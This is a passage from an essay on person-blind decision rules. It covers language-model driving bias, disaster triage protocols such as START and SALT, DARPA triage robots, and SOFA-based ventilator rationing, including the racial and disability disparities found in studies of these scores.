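Some developers now want general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, which creates a more direct problem. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added facts about the person and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of cases when the description did not mention gender, in 61% when the pedestrian was female and in 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped in at least 99.6% of cases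 for every disability label except "paralysed", for which it stopped in 95%. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with differences of about half a percentage point.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how current models behave. The results also differ from those on detectors because these models received personal characteristics as inputs, which a person-blind rule would forbid. Developers would have to enforce that rule actively, because the model that turned the street images into text mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked to.

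### Possible repairs

The simplest answer to the helmet problem is for the car to ignore protective equipment when it chooses between people. With the figures used earlier, a coin toss between a helmeted and a bareheaded rider leads to 0.4 expected deaths, compared with 0.3 if the car always hits the helmeted one. That difference matters, but such choices are rare, and ignoring the helmet answers both the fairness and the incentive objections. There is less reason to ignore helmets in ordinary driving, because a car can give a bareheaded cyclist extra room without wronging a helmeted one, as long as the helmeted cyclist still gets the usual distance. The car must take reflective clothing into account, however, because it has to recognise the person wearing it.

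A designer might instead cap the influence of equipment, for example by letting a helmet lower the estimated risk by no more than 5 percentage points. This would help when the two paths differ in other ways, such as speed. When they are otherwise equal, it changes nothing, because a planner that picks the lowest risk will choose 45% over 50% just as it would choose 30% over 50%. Capping the helmeted rider's chance of being hit would work better. With a cap of 60%, expected deaths would be 0.38, only slightly fewer than the 0.40 from a coin toss, and some of the unfairness would remain.

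Using one curve for everyone keeps age and sex out of the program, but someone still has to decide whose body the curve describes. An average curve understates the danger to older people. A designer could instead use the curve for a frail adult and have the car treat every pedestrian as that vulnerable. The car would then slow down earlier for everyone without guessing anyone's age, though its passengers' journeys would take longer. This seems the best person-blind option for ordinary driving. It would not resolve the choice between the two pedestrians at 30 km/h, since both would get the same higher estimate.

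Yoldas and colleagues found that, on average, language models tended to stop more often when the description contained no information about the pedestrian's identity, so they suggest removing such information from the input. This would help with language models, but it can't help a detector that misses children, because a child is just as small in the image whether or not the software labels her.

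Finding out whether a physical measure singles out a group requires testing its results by group. Yoldas and colleagues propose running such tests before deployment, and Kidd and Spivey want testing organisations to vary the mannequin's clothing. Testers need information about people's groups that a person-blind car is not allowed to use. Yoldas and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of their image test because it refused to guess the gender or ethnicity of people in pictures. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by having people label the test images, which kept the labels separate from the software's inputs.

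A test for disparities also needs a definition of equality. The coin toss between the younger and the older pedestrian would pass a test that compares how often cars hit each group, but fail one that compares how often each group dies. A regulator has to choose between these tests, and either choice gives up something the other would protect. Disparities in detection are easier to regulate, because making a car detect children as reliably as adults doesn't have to put anyone else in danger.

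## Sorting disaster casualties by vital signs

Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, insisted that the most dangerously wounded be treated first, regardless of rank. Modern disaster triage keeps this principle and adds measurements. Responders count breaths, feel for a pulse and follow a published rule, without needing to know who the casualty is. Defenders of person-blind machines can therefore point to a practice that already works roughly as they propose.

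Disaster triage also has a widely accepted aim, which crash software lacks. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, a study of two sorting methods, describes this aim as a shift from the best possible care for each patient to the best possible treatment for the greatest number. Premise 4, that the measurable quantities are enough to decide, is most plausible where people already agree on such an aim. But triage methods with the same aim can still put different patients first.

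### START, step by step

Hospital staff and firefighters in Newport Beach, California, developed Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, or START, in 1983, and responders across the United States still use it. *Usability evaluation of a glove-type wearable device for efficient biometric collection* lists its four indicators as walking, breathing, circulation and mental status. A responder checks them in order and stops when one determines the casualty's category.

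1. Ask everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot. They are green, meaning that their injuries are minor.
2. Check whether each remaining person is breathing. If not, open the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe is red, which means immediate treatment. Someone who does not is black, which means dead or beyond help.
3. Count the breaths. More than 30 a minute is red.
4. Check the circulation. A missing pulse at the wrist is red, and so is a pressed fingernail that takes more than two seconds to regain its colour.
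5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Someone who can't follow it is red, and everyone left is yellow, which means that treatment can wait a while.

Suppose a responder reaches four people after a station roof collapses.

| Casualty | Walks | Breaths per minute | Wrist pulse | Follows commands | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government minister, 61 | Yes | – | – | – | Green |
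| Homeless man, 45 | No | 34 | Yes | Yes | Red |
| Heart surgeon, 38 | No | 22 | Yes | Yes | Yellow |
| Student, 19 | No | None, even with the airway open | – | – | Black |

Responders treat the homeless man first, then the surgeon, then the minister. They return to the student only after treating the others, although she had the most years ahead of her. If the minister and the homeless man swapped measurements, they would also swap categories. START has no step for considering the surgeon's job, even though somebody might want to treat her first so that she can help the rest.

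If START puts ten people in the red category and there are two ambulances, it doesn't determine which of the ten should go first, although their chances of survival may differ widely. A casualty's category also doesn't depend on the number of ambulances.

### Three other methods

SALT stands for Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport. A responder first calls on people to walk, then to wave, and begins with those who do neither or who are visibly bleeding to death. The responder gives quick treatments, such as a tourniquet, before assigning a final category. If someone is breathing but fails one of the checks, for example because they have no pulse at the wrist, the responder uses judgment to decide whether they are likely to survive with the resources available. They are categorized as red if so, and as grey, or "expectant", if not.

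The Revised Trauma Score has a different purpose, which is to express how badly hurt someone is as a number. It gives 0 to 4 points each for consciousness (G), systolic blood pressure (S) and breathing rate (R), and then weights them:

RTS = 0.9368 G + 0.7326 S + 0.2908 R

The best possible score is 7.84, and a lower score means a more serious injury. Statisticians chose the weights to predict survival among past trauma patients. A point for consciousness counts more than three times as much as a point for breathing, so normal breathing can't easily hide a severe head injury.

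The weights can reverse an order that START produces. Suppose one casualty is alert, with normal blood pressure, but takes 32 breaths a minute. Another has normal breathing and blood pressure. She is drowsy and confused but can squeeze a hand when asked. Her score of 12 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the usual measure of consciousness, gives her 3 points for G.

| | Alert, breathing fast | Drowsy, breathing normally |
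|---|---|---|
| START | Red | Yellow |
| Points without weights | 11 | 11 |
| Revised Trauma Score | 7.55 | 6.90 |

START puts the alert casualty first, the weighted score rates the drowsy one as worse, and the unweighted point system gives them equal scores. None of the three methods uses information about who the casualties are.

The Sacco method, named after the mathematician William Sacco, combines each patient's breathing rate, pulse and movement into a score from 0 to 12. It uses the records of past patients to estimate the chance of survival at each score. Experts estimated how quickly patients at each score get worse. A computer then works out which order of transport should save the most people with the ambulances and hospital places available.

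Suppose there is one ambulance for two casualties. A man with a head injury is red under START because he cannot follow commands. A woman with an abdominal wound is yellow because she breathes 26 times a minute, has a pulse and follows commands. The chances below are invented.

| Who goes first | Man's chance of survival | Woman's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man, as under START | 20% | 60% | 0.80 |
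| The woman, as under Sacco | 5% | 90% | 0.95 |

Waiting would lower the woman's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and the man's by 15, so she goes first under the Sacco method. Over 100 such incidents, this would save about 15 more people than sending the man first. If she were stable and waiting lowered her chance by only one point, he would go first. A second ambulance would remove the conflict, since both could leave at once.

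*Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* supports this approach, arguing that treating the worst injured first gives poor results when resources are scarce, and that priority should then go to less critical patients with better chances. That is right if the aim is to save the most lives. But the man could point out that he is in greater danger and that the ambulance could have reached him in time to help. Larrey's principle was to treat the most dangerously wounded first, and the Sacco method abandons it whenever doing so saves more people.

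### When the same reading means different things

START's limit of 30 breaths a minute is meant for adults. Children breathe faster, so in 1995 Lou Romig, a children's emergency doctor in Miami, created a version called JumpSTART. Under JumpSTART, a child who takes fewer than 15 or more than 45 breaths a minute is tagged red. A five-year-old who takes 36 breaths a minute and is otherwise well would be red under START but yellow under JumpSTART.

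No single limit works for both adults and children. With a limit of 30 breaths per minute, frightened children with minor injuries would compete for care with people who are dying, while a limit of 45 would lead responders to overlook an adult struggling at 40. Meaningful equal treatment requires at least a rough idea of age, and responders go by appearance when nobody knows it.

JumpSTART therefore breaks a person-blind rule without clearly breaking premise 2, just as the car does when it brakes earlier for a child. Responders use the child's age to interpret her breathing, not to decide how much her life counts.

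Another difference is harder to explain in this way. If a child is not breathing but has a pulse, the responder gives five rescue breaths before deciding on a category. An adult in the same state gets a black tag. Responders treat children differently because a child's heart more often keeps beating for a while after breathing stops, so rescue breaths are more likely to work. This reason concerns what treatment can achieve, and it seems sound. Still, some adults with a pulse might also have revived, and responders don't try rescue breaths on them because of their age.

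The case for considering old age is similar. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a review for a clinical guideline, describes Cross's analysis of 530,695 trauma patients. The analysis used the area under the curve to measure how well START predicted death in hospital. This is roughly the probability that a patient who died had a more urgent category than one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Plain START scored 0.846. Moving green patients over 75 up to yellow raised this to 0.858, and doing so for everyone over 60 gave 0.855.

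The improvement is real but small, and predicting deaths more accurately doesn't necessarily mean using ambulances better. Some of the older patients may have died of conditions that faster transport would not have changed, and moving older patients up makes younger yellow patients wait longer. On these figures, ignoring old age makes START only slightly less accurate, but ignoring childhood would make it misread a large share of healthy children.

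Sorting can put disabled people in the wrong category. An unhurt wheelchair user can't walk to the meeting point in the first step, so she can't be classed as green. If she breathes normally, has a pulse and follows commands, she is classed as yellow and gets priority over people with worse injuries who can walk. She may also have to stay in a dangerous place until someone checks her. A deaf man who doesn't hear the command to squeeze a hand could be classed as red.

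Errors like these move disabled people up the queue under START, but can move them down under a method that considers survival. If a woman's cerebral palsy prevents her from moving her arm on request, START would classify her as urgent. The Sacco method would give her a lower movement score and a lower estimated chance of survival, and might put her behind somebody with better prospects. Both results would reflect her cerebral palsy rather than her injuries. Information about her disability from a companion or a medical bracelet could correct the mistake, but only if the responder is allowed to use it. Survival scores in intensive care raise the same difficulty.

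### Deciding when to stop

On an ordinary day, paramedics would try to revive the student from the station. In a disaster they don't, because several other people could die while they worked on her. Her black tag records that she isn't breathing, but the rule that paramedics stop when someone isn't breathing is a decision about how to use their time.

SALT makes this easier to see by separating the dead from the expectant. The same injuries and readings can make someone red after a bus crash and grey after an earthquake, depending on how many other people need help. This is still person-blind, but the readings alone can't determine who is expectant, because someone has to decide how small a chance of survival is too small. With a 20% chance, the man with the head injury might be red for one responder and grey for another.

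In *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, two nurses with no training in SALT or experience of mass casualties sorted 100 patients. The first nurse, using the usual method, correctly sorted 87.5% of the patients with fatal injuries (grey) but only 23% of those who needed treatment at once (red), and labelled most of the other red patients yellow.

### How well the protocols find urgent cases

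Triage can go wrong by putting people in a category that is too urgent (over-triage) or not urgent enough (under-triage). *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* explains that over-triage can overwhelm hospitals, that under-triage can delay care for the sickest patients, and that both lead to deaths.

Evidence from real disasters is scarce. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* summarises an analysis by Kahn and colleagues of a train crash in which paramedics had used START. Every victim who belonged in the red category had received a red tag, but the 95% confidence interval for this rate ran from 16% to 100%, as it would with only two such patients. START also placed many people in too urgent a category. A victim with a worse outcome had an 81% chance of having received a more urgent tag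 than one with a better outcome.

A hospital study found the opposite problem. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* reports that Bhalla and colleagues applied START to 100 trauma patients and found 12% over-triage and 33% under-triage. Only 13.8% of the patients who should have been tagged red were tagged red, or 4 out of 29. Many of the others presumably had serious injuries that hadn't yet affected their breathing, pulse or alertness, and a rule based only on current vital signs will miss such people.

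Results from larger datasets are more encouraging, although they come from ordinary trauma patients rather than disaster casualties. The guideline review also reports an analysis by Malik of 195,709 patients, in which START predicted death in adults under 65 with an area under the curve of 0.80. The Modified Physiological Triage Tool, which British researchers designed to find people who need life-saving treatment, reached 0.46 on the same test, slightly worse than chance. Failing to predict death doesn't show that the tool fails at its intended purpose, because people who need an operation and get it often survive.

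The measurements are also less objective than they look. According to the study of the wearable glove, responders judge START's indicators quickly and qualitatively, relying on experience. Premise 3 requires only that one can measure the quantities without ranking people, and START meets that requirement. But a tired responder may miscount breaths in the dark, so START is weak support for the claim that physical measures are more reliable than human judgment.

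### Robots and drones

Machines could count more consistently and reach places that responders can't. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition run by the US military's research agency, ended in November 2026. Its program manager, Jeremy Pamplin, a doctor and retired army colonel, described existing triage methods as "time consuming and fragile" (DARPA, 2025). According to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), drones and ground robots should pick out casualties for medics to examine by hand. Later, sensors on their bodies would help predict which casualties need a life-saving procedure.

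The machines' reports were nearly person-blind. DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a page on the 2025 round, lists what teams had to report: location, severe bleeding, breathing difficulty, heart and breathing rates, wounds and alertness. No field covered age, sex or identity. Teams gained 4 points for a correct answer about severe bleeding and lost 2 for a wrong one, so guessing raised a team's expected score whenever the guess had more than a one in three chance of being right. Teams lost the same 2 points for missing a severe bleed as for reporting one that wasn't there, although in a real disaster the first mistake could kill someone and the second would waste a few minutes of a medic's time.

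In the final, medics and machines worked together. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, finding casualties quickly and sorting them quickly each counted for 25% of the score, the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time counted for 20%, and decisions about evacuation counted for 30%. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million prize. One scenario was a tornado at an open-air market with 54 simulated casualties. Violante's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (2026) describes some of them as trapped in collapsed buildings or slumped in cars.

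*Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that rescuers with robot dogs and drones found every casualty, while medics without them found about half. This may matter more than any improvement in sorting, because casualties can't be sorted until someone finds them. The robots still needed human supervision for about 40% of their routes.

RoboScout's robot dogs measure a pulse without touching anyone. A camera records tiny changes in skin colour as blood flows, and software turns them into a heart rate. A 3D camera tracks chest movement to count breaths. The team won recognition for the most accurate vital signs in the competition. A separate AI model, Morty, uses information from real trauma cases to estimate each person's evacuation priority. Anyone can read START's thresholds and see that age is not among them, but to check whether a trained model uses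 age, an inspector would have to change a casualty's apparent age, keep the injuries the same and see whether the priority changes.

Remote readings have been much less reliable elsewhere. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, cites a study in which a drone's heart-rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute and failed altogether in a third of recordings. The 2025 round of the DARPA competition gave credit only for heart-rate estimates within 5 beats. It accepted breathing rates within 3 breaths of the true figure, but an error of 3 could still move a casualty from yellow to red by reading 29 breaths a minute as 32.

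Motion, dirt, blood and skin tone affect the drone's heart-rate estimates. Longo warns that technical uncertainty can lead to unequal access to care, and wants tests to count missed people, unusable readings and reversed priorities as well as average accuracy. Most existing tests use healthy volunteers with simulated injuries. Their pulses are normal, so a system that performs well on them might do worse on people in shock.

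### Filling in what the sensors miss

A robot in a smoky field often gets no reading. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to fill these gaps with a Bayesian network, which uses known facts to update the probabilities of unknown ones. Three emergency-medicine experts supplied the rules, and engineers turned their wording into probabilities, so "almost always" became a value between 0.8 and 0.95. If a camera detects a head wound but can't see the eyes, the network puts the probability that they are closed at 0.7.

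The team tested the network on 20 simulated casualties in the first round of the DARPA competition, with nine things to report about each, or 180 in all. The robot gave 55 answers without the network, 25 of them right, and 171 with it, 96 of them right. The share of all 180 items that the system got right rose from 14% to 53%, mostly because it answered more often. The share of its answers that were right rose only from 46% to 56%.

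For severe bleeding, perhaps the most important item, the network could answer only "present" or "absent", and it was right in 12 of 19 cases. The robot's sensors had provided no readings on head injuries, but the network still gave 19 answers, based on other signs and the experts' assumptions, and got 15 right. A medic who reads "head normal" on a screen should therefore know that no camera may have seen the head. Rusiecki and colleagues intend the system to support responders, not replace them, which is clearly the right role at this level of accuracy.

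The experts' rules could also lead to mistakes about people with disabilities. One rule is that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, which is true of a fresh injury. If a camera mistook a man's old amputation for a new one, the network would infer that he was bleeding heavily and send a medic to him ahead of someone who really was.

### Leaving death to people

Longo describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol for using drones to check casualties for major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life, and to give instructions through a loudspeaker. The protocol adds a violet category for cases in which it would be unethical to classify someone as dead from a distance.

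There is also a practical reason for this. START allows a black tag only after a responder has opened the airway, which a drone can't do. A camera may also miss shallow breathing under a thick coat, and a deaf person won't respond to a loudspeaker. A mistaken black tag is more serious than a mistaken red one, which wastes some time, because it can keep responders from checking the person again.

The drawback of the violet category is that a medic who checks ten motionless people, most of them dead, reaches the living later. Responders could reduce this delay by sending the drone back for a second look or by checking violet casualties on the way to red ones. The medic who arrives must still decide when to stop trying to save someone.

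### Copying the medic's values

DARPA's In the Moment program, which began in 2022, took almost the opposite approach to disagreement. It studied triage decisions on which experts differ and no answer is clearly right, first in small military units and then in mass-casualty incidents. Researchers looked for attributes, such as willingness to take risks, that explain why medics decide differently. They then tried to build software that makes the decisions a particular medic would, and tested whether people were more willing to hand decisions to software whose decisions reflected their values.

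Some of these attributes concern choices that START doesn't settle. Two medics may disagree about whether to treat a patient with a small chance of survival or one who will probably live but might lose a leg, even if neither medic cares who the patients are. Software that copies one medic's choices could still be person-blind.

Other attributes involve the person. Researchers at Kitware, a software company in the program, wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, which means giving people what they deserve for their conduct. If the driver who caused a crash has worse injuries than his victims, START would send him first, but a medic who cares about desert might treat him after them, and software aligned with that medic would do the same.

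Both DARPA programs are compatible with premise 1, that reasonable people disagree about whose life should count for more. A person-blind protocol keeps the disputed facts out of the decision, whereas In the Moment aims to identify a trusted person's views and reproduce them. The second approach can also handle cases that the measurements don't settle. But the injured driver has no say in which medic the software resembles, and his place in the queue could depend on it. He also has no say in which human medic arrives, but an army could apply one medic's judgment in every unit by installing the software.

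## Rationing intensive care by chance of survival

A hospital that runs short of ventilators has more time to decide than a responder at a collapsed station, but each decision commits equipment for much longer. At six hospitals around Boston in spring 2020, the median patient on a ventilator needed it for ten days, according to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022). Other patients arrive during that time, and some may have a better chance of surviving than the patient already on the ventilator.

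When COVID-19 threatened to cause such shortages, American states wrote or revised their crisis standards of care, plans for emergencies that overwhelm hospitals. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, report that under every American plan, hospitals would abandon first come, first served and give intensive care to the patients most likely to survive. Most plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, to estimate that likelihood. The Boston hospitals scored their patients in advance but found enough extra beds and ventilators, so they never had to turn anyone away. The evidence on these plans therefore comes from working out who would have received care under them.

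### From six organs to a priority band

SOFA scores six organ systems, each by its own measurement: the lungs (oxygen in the blood), the circulation (blood pressure), the kidneys (creatinine), the liver (bilirubin), clotting (platelets) and the brain (the Glasgow Coma Scale). Each system gets 0 points if it works normally and up to 4 if it is failing, so the total runs from 0 to 24. A patient with severe pneumonia might get 3 points for her lungs and 1 for her blood pressure, for a total of 4. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, European specialists drew up the score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing; they did not design it to decide who gets a ventilator.

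SOFA's six measurements don't include age, sex, race or disability, so it is about as close as a medical score can get to a rule that ignores who the patient is. But hospitals can't use the scores to allocate intensive care until somebody divides them into priority bands. Miller and colleagues compared three widely copied sets of bands.

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
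| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

When a shortage is so severe that only the first band receives care, a patient with a score of 7 would get a ventilator under the New York and Maryland bands but not under Pennsylvania's. In Miller and colleagues' data, about 68% of intensive-care stays fell into Pennsylvania's first band and 88% into Maryland's, so a hospital could easily have more first-priority patients than ventilators and would then need another rule to choose among them.

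Massachusetts combined SOFA with a judgment about the patient's underlying conditions. A patient got 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 for 6 to 9, 3 for 10 to 12 and 4 for anything higher. A serious underlying condition added 2 points, and one likely to cause death within a year added 4. Totals of 1 or 2 meant highest priority, 3 to 5 intermediate and 6 to 8 lowest.

SOFA contributed at most 4 points, so it could not put anyone in the lowest band by itself. Suppose a previously healthy woman has a SOFA score of 16, and a man with a score of 7 has a disease that will probably kill him within a year. She gets 4 points and he gets 6, so she goes first. In Miller and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of patients with scores of 15 or more died in hospital, compared with one in eight of those with scores of 6 to 8. She could get priority despite her much worse immediate chances because the plan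 was also meant to save years of life, a separate goal from saving lives.

### Testing the score by race

Miller and colleagues checked whether the same score meant the same risk for Black and White patients. They used records of 111,885 intensive-care stays by 95,549 patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The two groups had almost the same scores, with a median of 4 in each, so comparing only the scores would have revealed little wrong. But under Pennsylvania's bands, 2.7% of the Black patients in the first band died, compared with 3.8% of the White patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points under the other two plans.

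On average, then, SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Miller and colleagues calculated that raising the cut-offs by two points for Black patients would equalise the odds of death among those who qualified for care. By that standard, using Pennsylvania's bands in a severe shortage would wrongly deny care in 15.6% of Black patients' stays. In a mild shortage, when only the fourth band is denied care, the figure would be 2.3%, but those 379 stays are more than half of the 669 that the plan would exclude.

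The figure of 15.6% is probably too high for a hospital whose only aim is to save the most lives. The two-point correction equalises the average risk of everyone who qualifies, and Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average, which lowers their average risk. Such a hospital would instead compare the risks of the next patients in line at the cut-off. The correction would promote Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, who are in Pennsylvania's second band. In that band, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died. Black patients' death rate was lower here too, but both rates are far above the rate in the first band, so many of the promoted patients would have had a higher risk than White patients who already qualified.

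*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found the same error in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, this wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the first band. These patients made up about 81% of the Black patients in the lower bands, as one of the researchers explains in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*. A second score, based largely on laboratory tests, predicted deaths better than SOFA (area under the curve 0.76 compared with 0.68) but erred in the same direction.

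Smaller studies of COVID-19 patients are less consistent. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports that Black patients in one large health system had higher SOFA scores but no significant difference in hospital deaths, which fits the larger studies. A study at two Florida hospitals found no racial difference in priority, but Miller and colleagues point out that it compared only how many patients of each race fell into each band, not how many survived.

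### What creatinine adds to the score

Part of the error probably comes from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level usually means the kidneys are failing. But Black patients have higher average levels than White patients whose kidneys work equally well, and they are more likely to have chronic kidney disease. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients. SOFA scores a creatinine level that has been high for years much as it scores sudden kidney failure.

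Suppose two patients have equally severe pneumonia, which gives each of them 4 points. One also has chronic kidney disease, which adds 3 points. She would have scored those 3 points a month earlier, when she was well enough to work. Her total of 7 puts her in Pennsylvania's second band, while the other patient is in the first. Her kidney disease may well reduce her chance of survival somewhat, but if it does so by less than sudden kidney failure would, the score overstates her risk and she waits behind someone with similar prospects.

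In the records, Black patients had about 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score, which is consistent with this explanation. But creatinine can't fully explain the scores' errors, because the platelet score erred in the opposite direction. Miller and colleagues did not establish what caused either difference.

Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the racial error. But the score then misses patients whose kidneys have just failed. A hospital could instead count only the rise in creatinine above a patient's usual level, but this would require an earlier blood test, which people who seldom see a doctor may not have.

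Raising the cut-offs for Black patients would correct the error more directly, but it would make race an input. A person-blind rule forbids that, even when the purpose is to make equal scores correspond to equal risks. Miller and colleagues mention that a hospital could instead reserve some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and apply the score separately within each group. This would not use race, but it would still use a fact about who the patients are.

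### An accurate score with unequal results

The Boston study shows that repairing the score might not remove the disparity. Riviello and colleagues applied the Massachusetts system to 498 patients in April and May 2020. It placed 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest band, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). But they found no sign that the system misjudged either group's risk, and it predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients. Black patients were sicker on average when they arrived, and 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients.

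These numbers are small. The difference between Black patients and everyone else only just reached statistical significance, and the difference between Black and White patients did not. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest calibration error. But the mechanism is plausible. If poverty, crowded housing or worse medical care made some people sicker, they would get lower priority for ventilators even with an accurate, unbiased score.

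Drawing lots would ignore how sick people are, so Riviello and colleagues also simulated a lottery. They took the 244 patients who had needed a ventilator and assumed that anyone denied one would die. The table gives the deaths beyond those that actually occurred.

| Shortage | Extra deaths with the score | Extra deaths with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 140 patients go without | 76 | 88 |
| 30 patients go without | 8 | 23 |

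In the milder shortage, the lottery led to nearly three times as many additional deaths as the score. In the severe shortage, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The lottery also did not consistently reduce deaths in any racial group. This is a serious objection to replacing the score with a lottery for the sake of Black patients, because a procedure can make their odds of getting a ventilator more equal without saving more of them.

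### Scores that include age, and SOFA-2

SOFA ignores age, which makes it a poor guide to survival. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest, 90% of them with COVID-19. The study developed a formula on one set of hospitals and tested it on another. In the test hospitals, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14%, but 31% died. A hospital that ignored age would therefore turn away some young patients in favour of old patients who were less likely to survive.

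Their formula adds 0.26 points to SOFA for every year of age above 18:

score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

In the test hospitals, this raised the area under the curve from 0.54, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.62. New York's three bands scored 0.51. Adding age also slightly reduced the overestimate of Black patients' deaths, because Black patients tend to become critically ill at a younger age. The formula predicted that 13.4% of Black patients would die, compared with SOFA's prediction of 13.6% and an actual death rate of 12.0%.

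The formula weights age heavily. A 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 would be in the first band under all three state plans, and a 30-year-old with a score of 12 would be in the last band in Pennsylvania and New York. With age included, the older patient scores 18.8 and the younger one 15.1, so the younger one goes first. The formula depends mostly on age because SOFA hardly predicted death among these patients. SOFA predicts death much better in other patients, and for them the same weights could give a ventilator to the wrong person. Hermsen and colleagues want the formula tested in other kinds of crisis.

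Specialists published a revised score, SOFA-2, in October 2025, after testing it on more than three million admissions in nine countries. It updates the thresholds and accounts for modern treatments. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an area under the curve of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original. The developers did not compare SOFA-2's accuracy across demographic groups, so Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, using data from 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital.

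They found no significant difference between racial groups in how well the new score distinguished survivors from those who died, but one patient in seven had no recorded race, and those patients died at nearly twice the average rate. The problem with age remained. Among patients with a SOFA-2 score of 10, 19.3% of those aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or older.

Both versions of the score also give an advantage to patients with missing test results. Researchers usually count a missing test as normal, and Hermsen and colleagues expect that doctors in a real shortage would use whatever results they had. An extra test could then lower a patient's priority but never raise it. In the Boston data, 58% of patients had no liver result.

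More complex machine-learning models might predict survival better. Hermsen and colleagues know of no hospital that has used one to ration life support, and they doubt that health agencies would adopt a model whose workings doctors cannot follow. SOFA is already easy to calculate automatically. Hermsen and colleagues did so from electronic records for every hour of each patient's stay.

### The disability objection

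SOFA compares a patient with a healthy body, so it counts impairments that long predate the illness. A man who is fully alert and follows instructions but has never been able to speak gets only 1 of the 5 points for speech on the Glasgow Coma Scale. His total of 11 out of 15 adds 2 points to his SOFA score. If pneumonia adds another 4, he has 6 points and falls into Pennsylvania's second band, while a man with the same pneumonia who can talk has 4 points and falls into the first. In a severe shortage, only the man who can talk gets a ventilator, although speech has no effect on either man's chance of surviving pneumonia.

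SOFA-2 still has this problem. It gives patients on dialysis for kidney failure the maximum 4 points for the kidneys, so someone who has had dialysis for years has 4 points before the new illness adds any.

A doctor could correct for such cases by scoring only what has changed since the patient fell ill. But this requires knowing about the disability, which a strictly person-blind rule would not allow.

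The first Massachusetts guidelines, published on 7 April 2020, added points directly for underlying conditions. Advocates objected that such conditions are more common among disabled people and ethnic minorities, and on 20 April the state issued a revision. It required doctors to judge whether a patient's underlying conditions would probably cause death within one year or within five.

The revision does not seem to have reduced the penalty. In Riviello and colleagues' data, 19 of 230 patients (8%) received the maximum of 4 points under the old wording, and 43 of 268 (16%) received it under the new one. These were different patients, so the wording may not explain the increase. But under the revision, doctors were asked to estimate for themselves how long a patient would live, and their estimates could reflect the assumptions about disability that the advocates feared.

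Complaints about other states went to the Office for Civil Rights, part of the federal health department. According to Hermsen and colleagues, the office issued guidance in 2020 that hospitals should not deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgments of a person's relative worth. It closed a complaint against Pennsylvania in April 2020 and one against Tennessee in June, after both states revised their plans to protect disabled people. In 2021 it helped Arizona guard against discrimination based on disability and age.

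Many states responded by giving age less weight or dropping it. Hermsen and colleagues think this was a mistake. The guidance was not binding and no court tested it, and American law allows more use of age than of race, sex or disability, for example when age is a proxy for something that cannot be measured directly. They argue that a patient's chance of survival cannot be measured directly, so age can be used as a proxy for it. This is a strong argument for using age to predict survival, but it would not support favouring younger patients over older ones with the same chance of survival.

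### The German decisions

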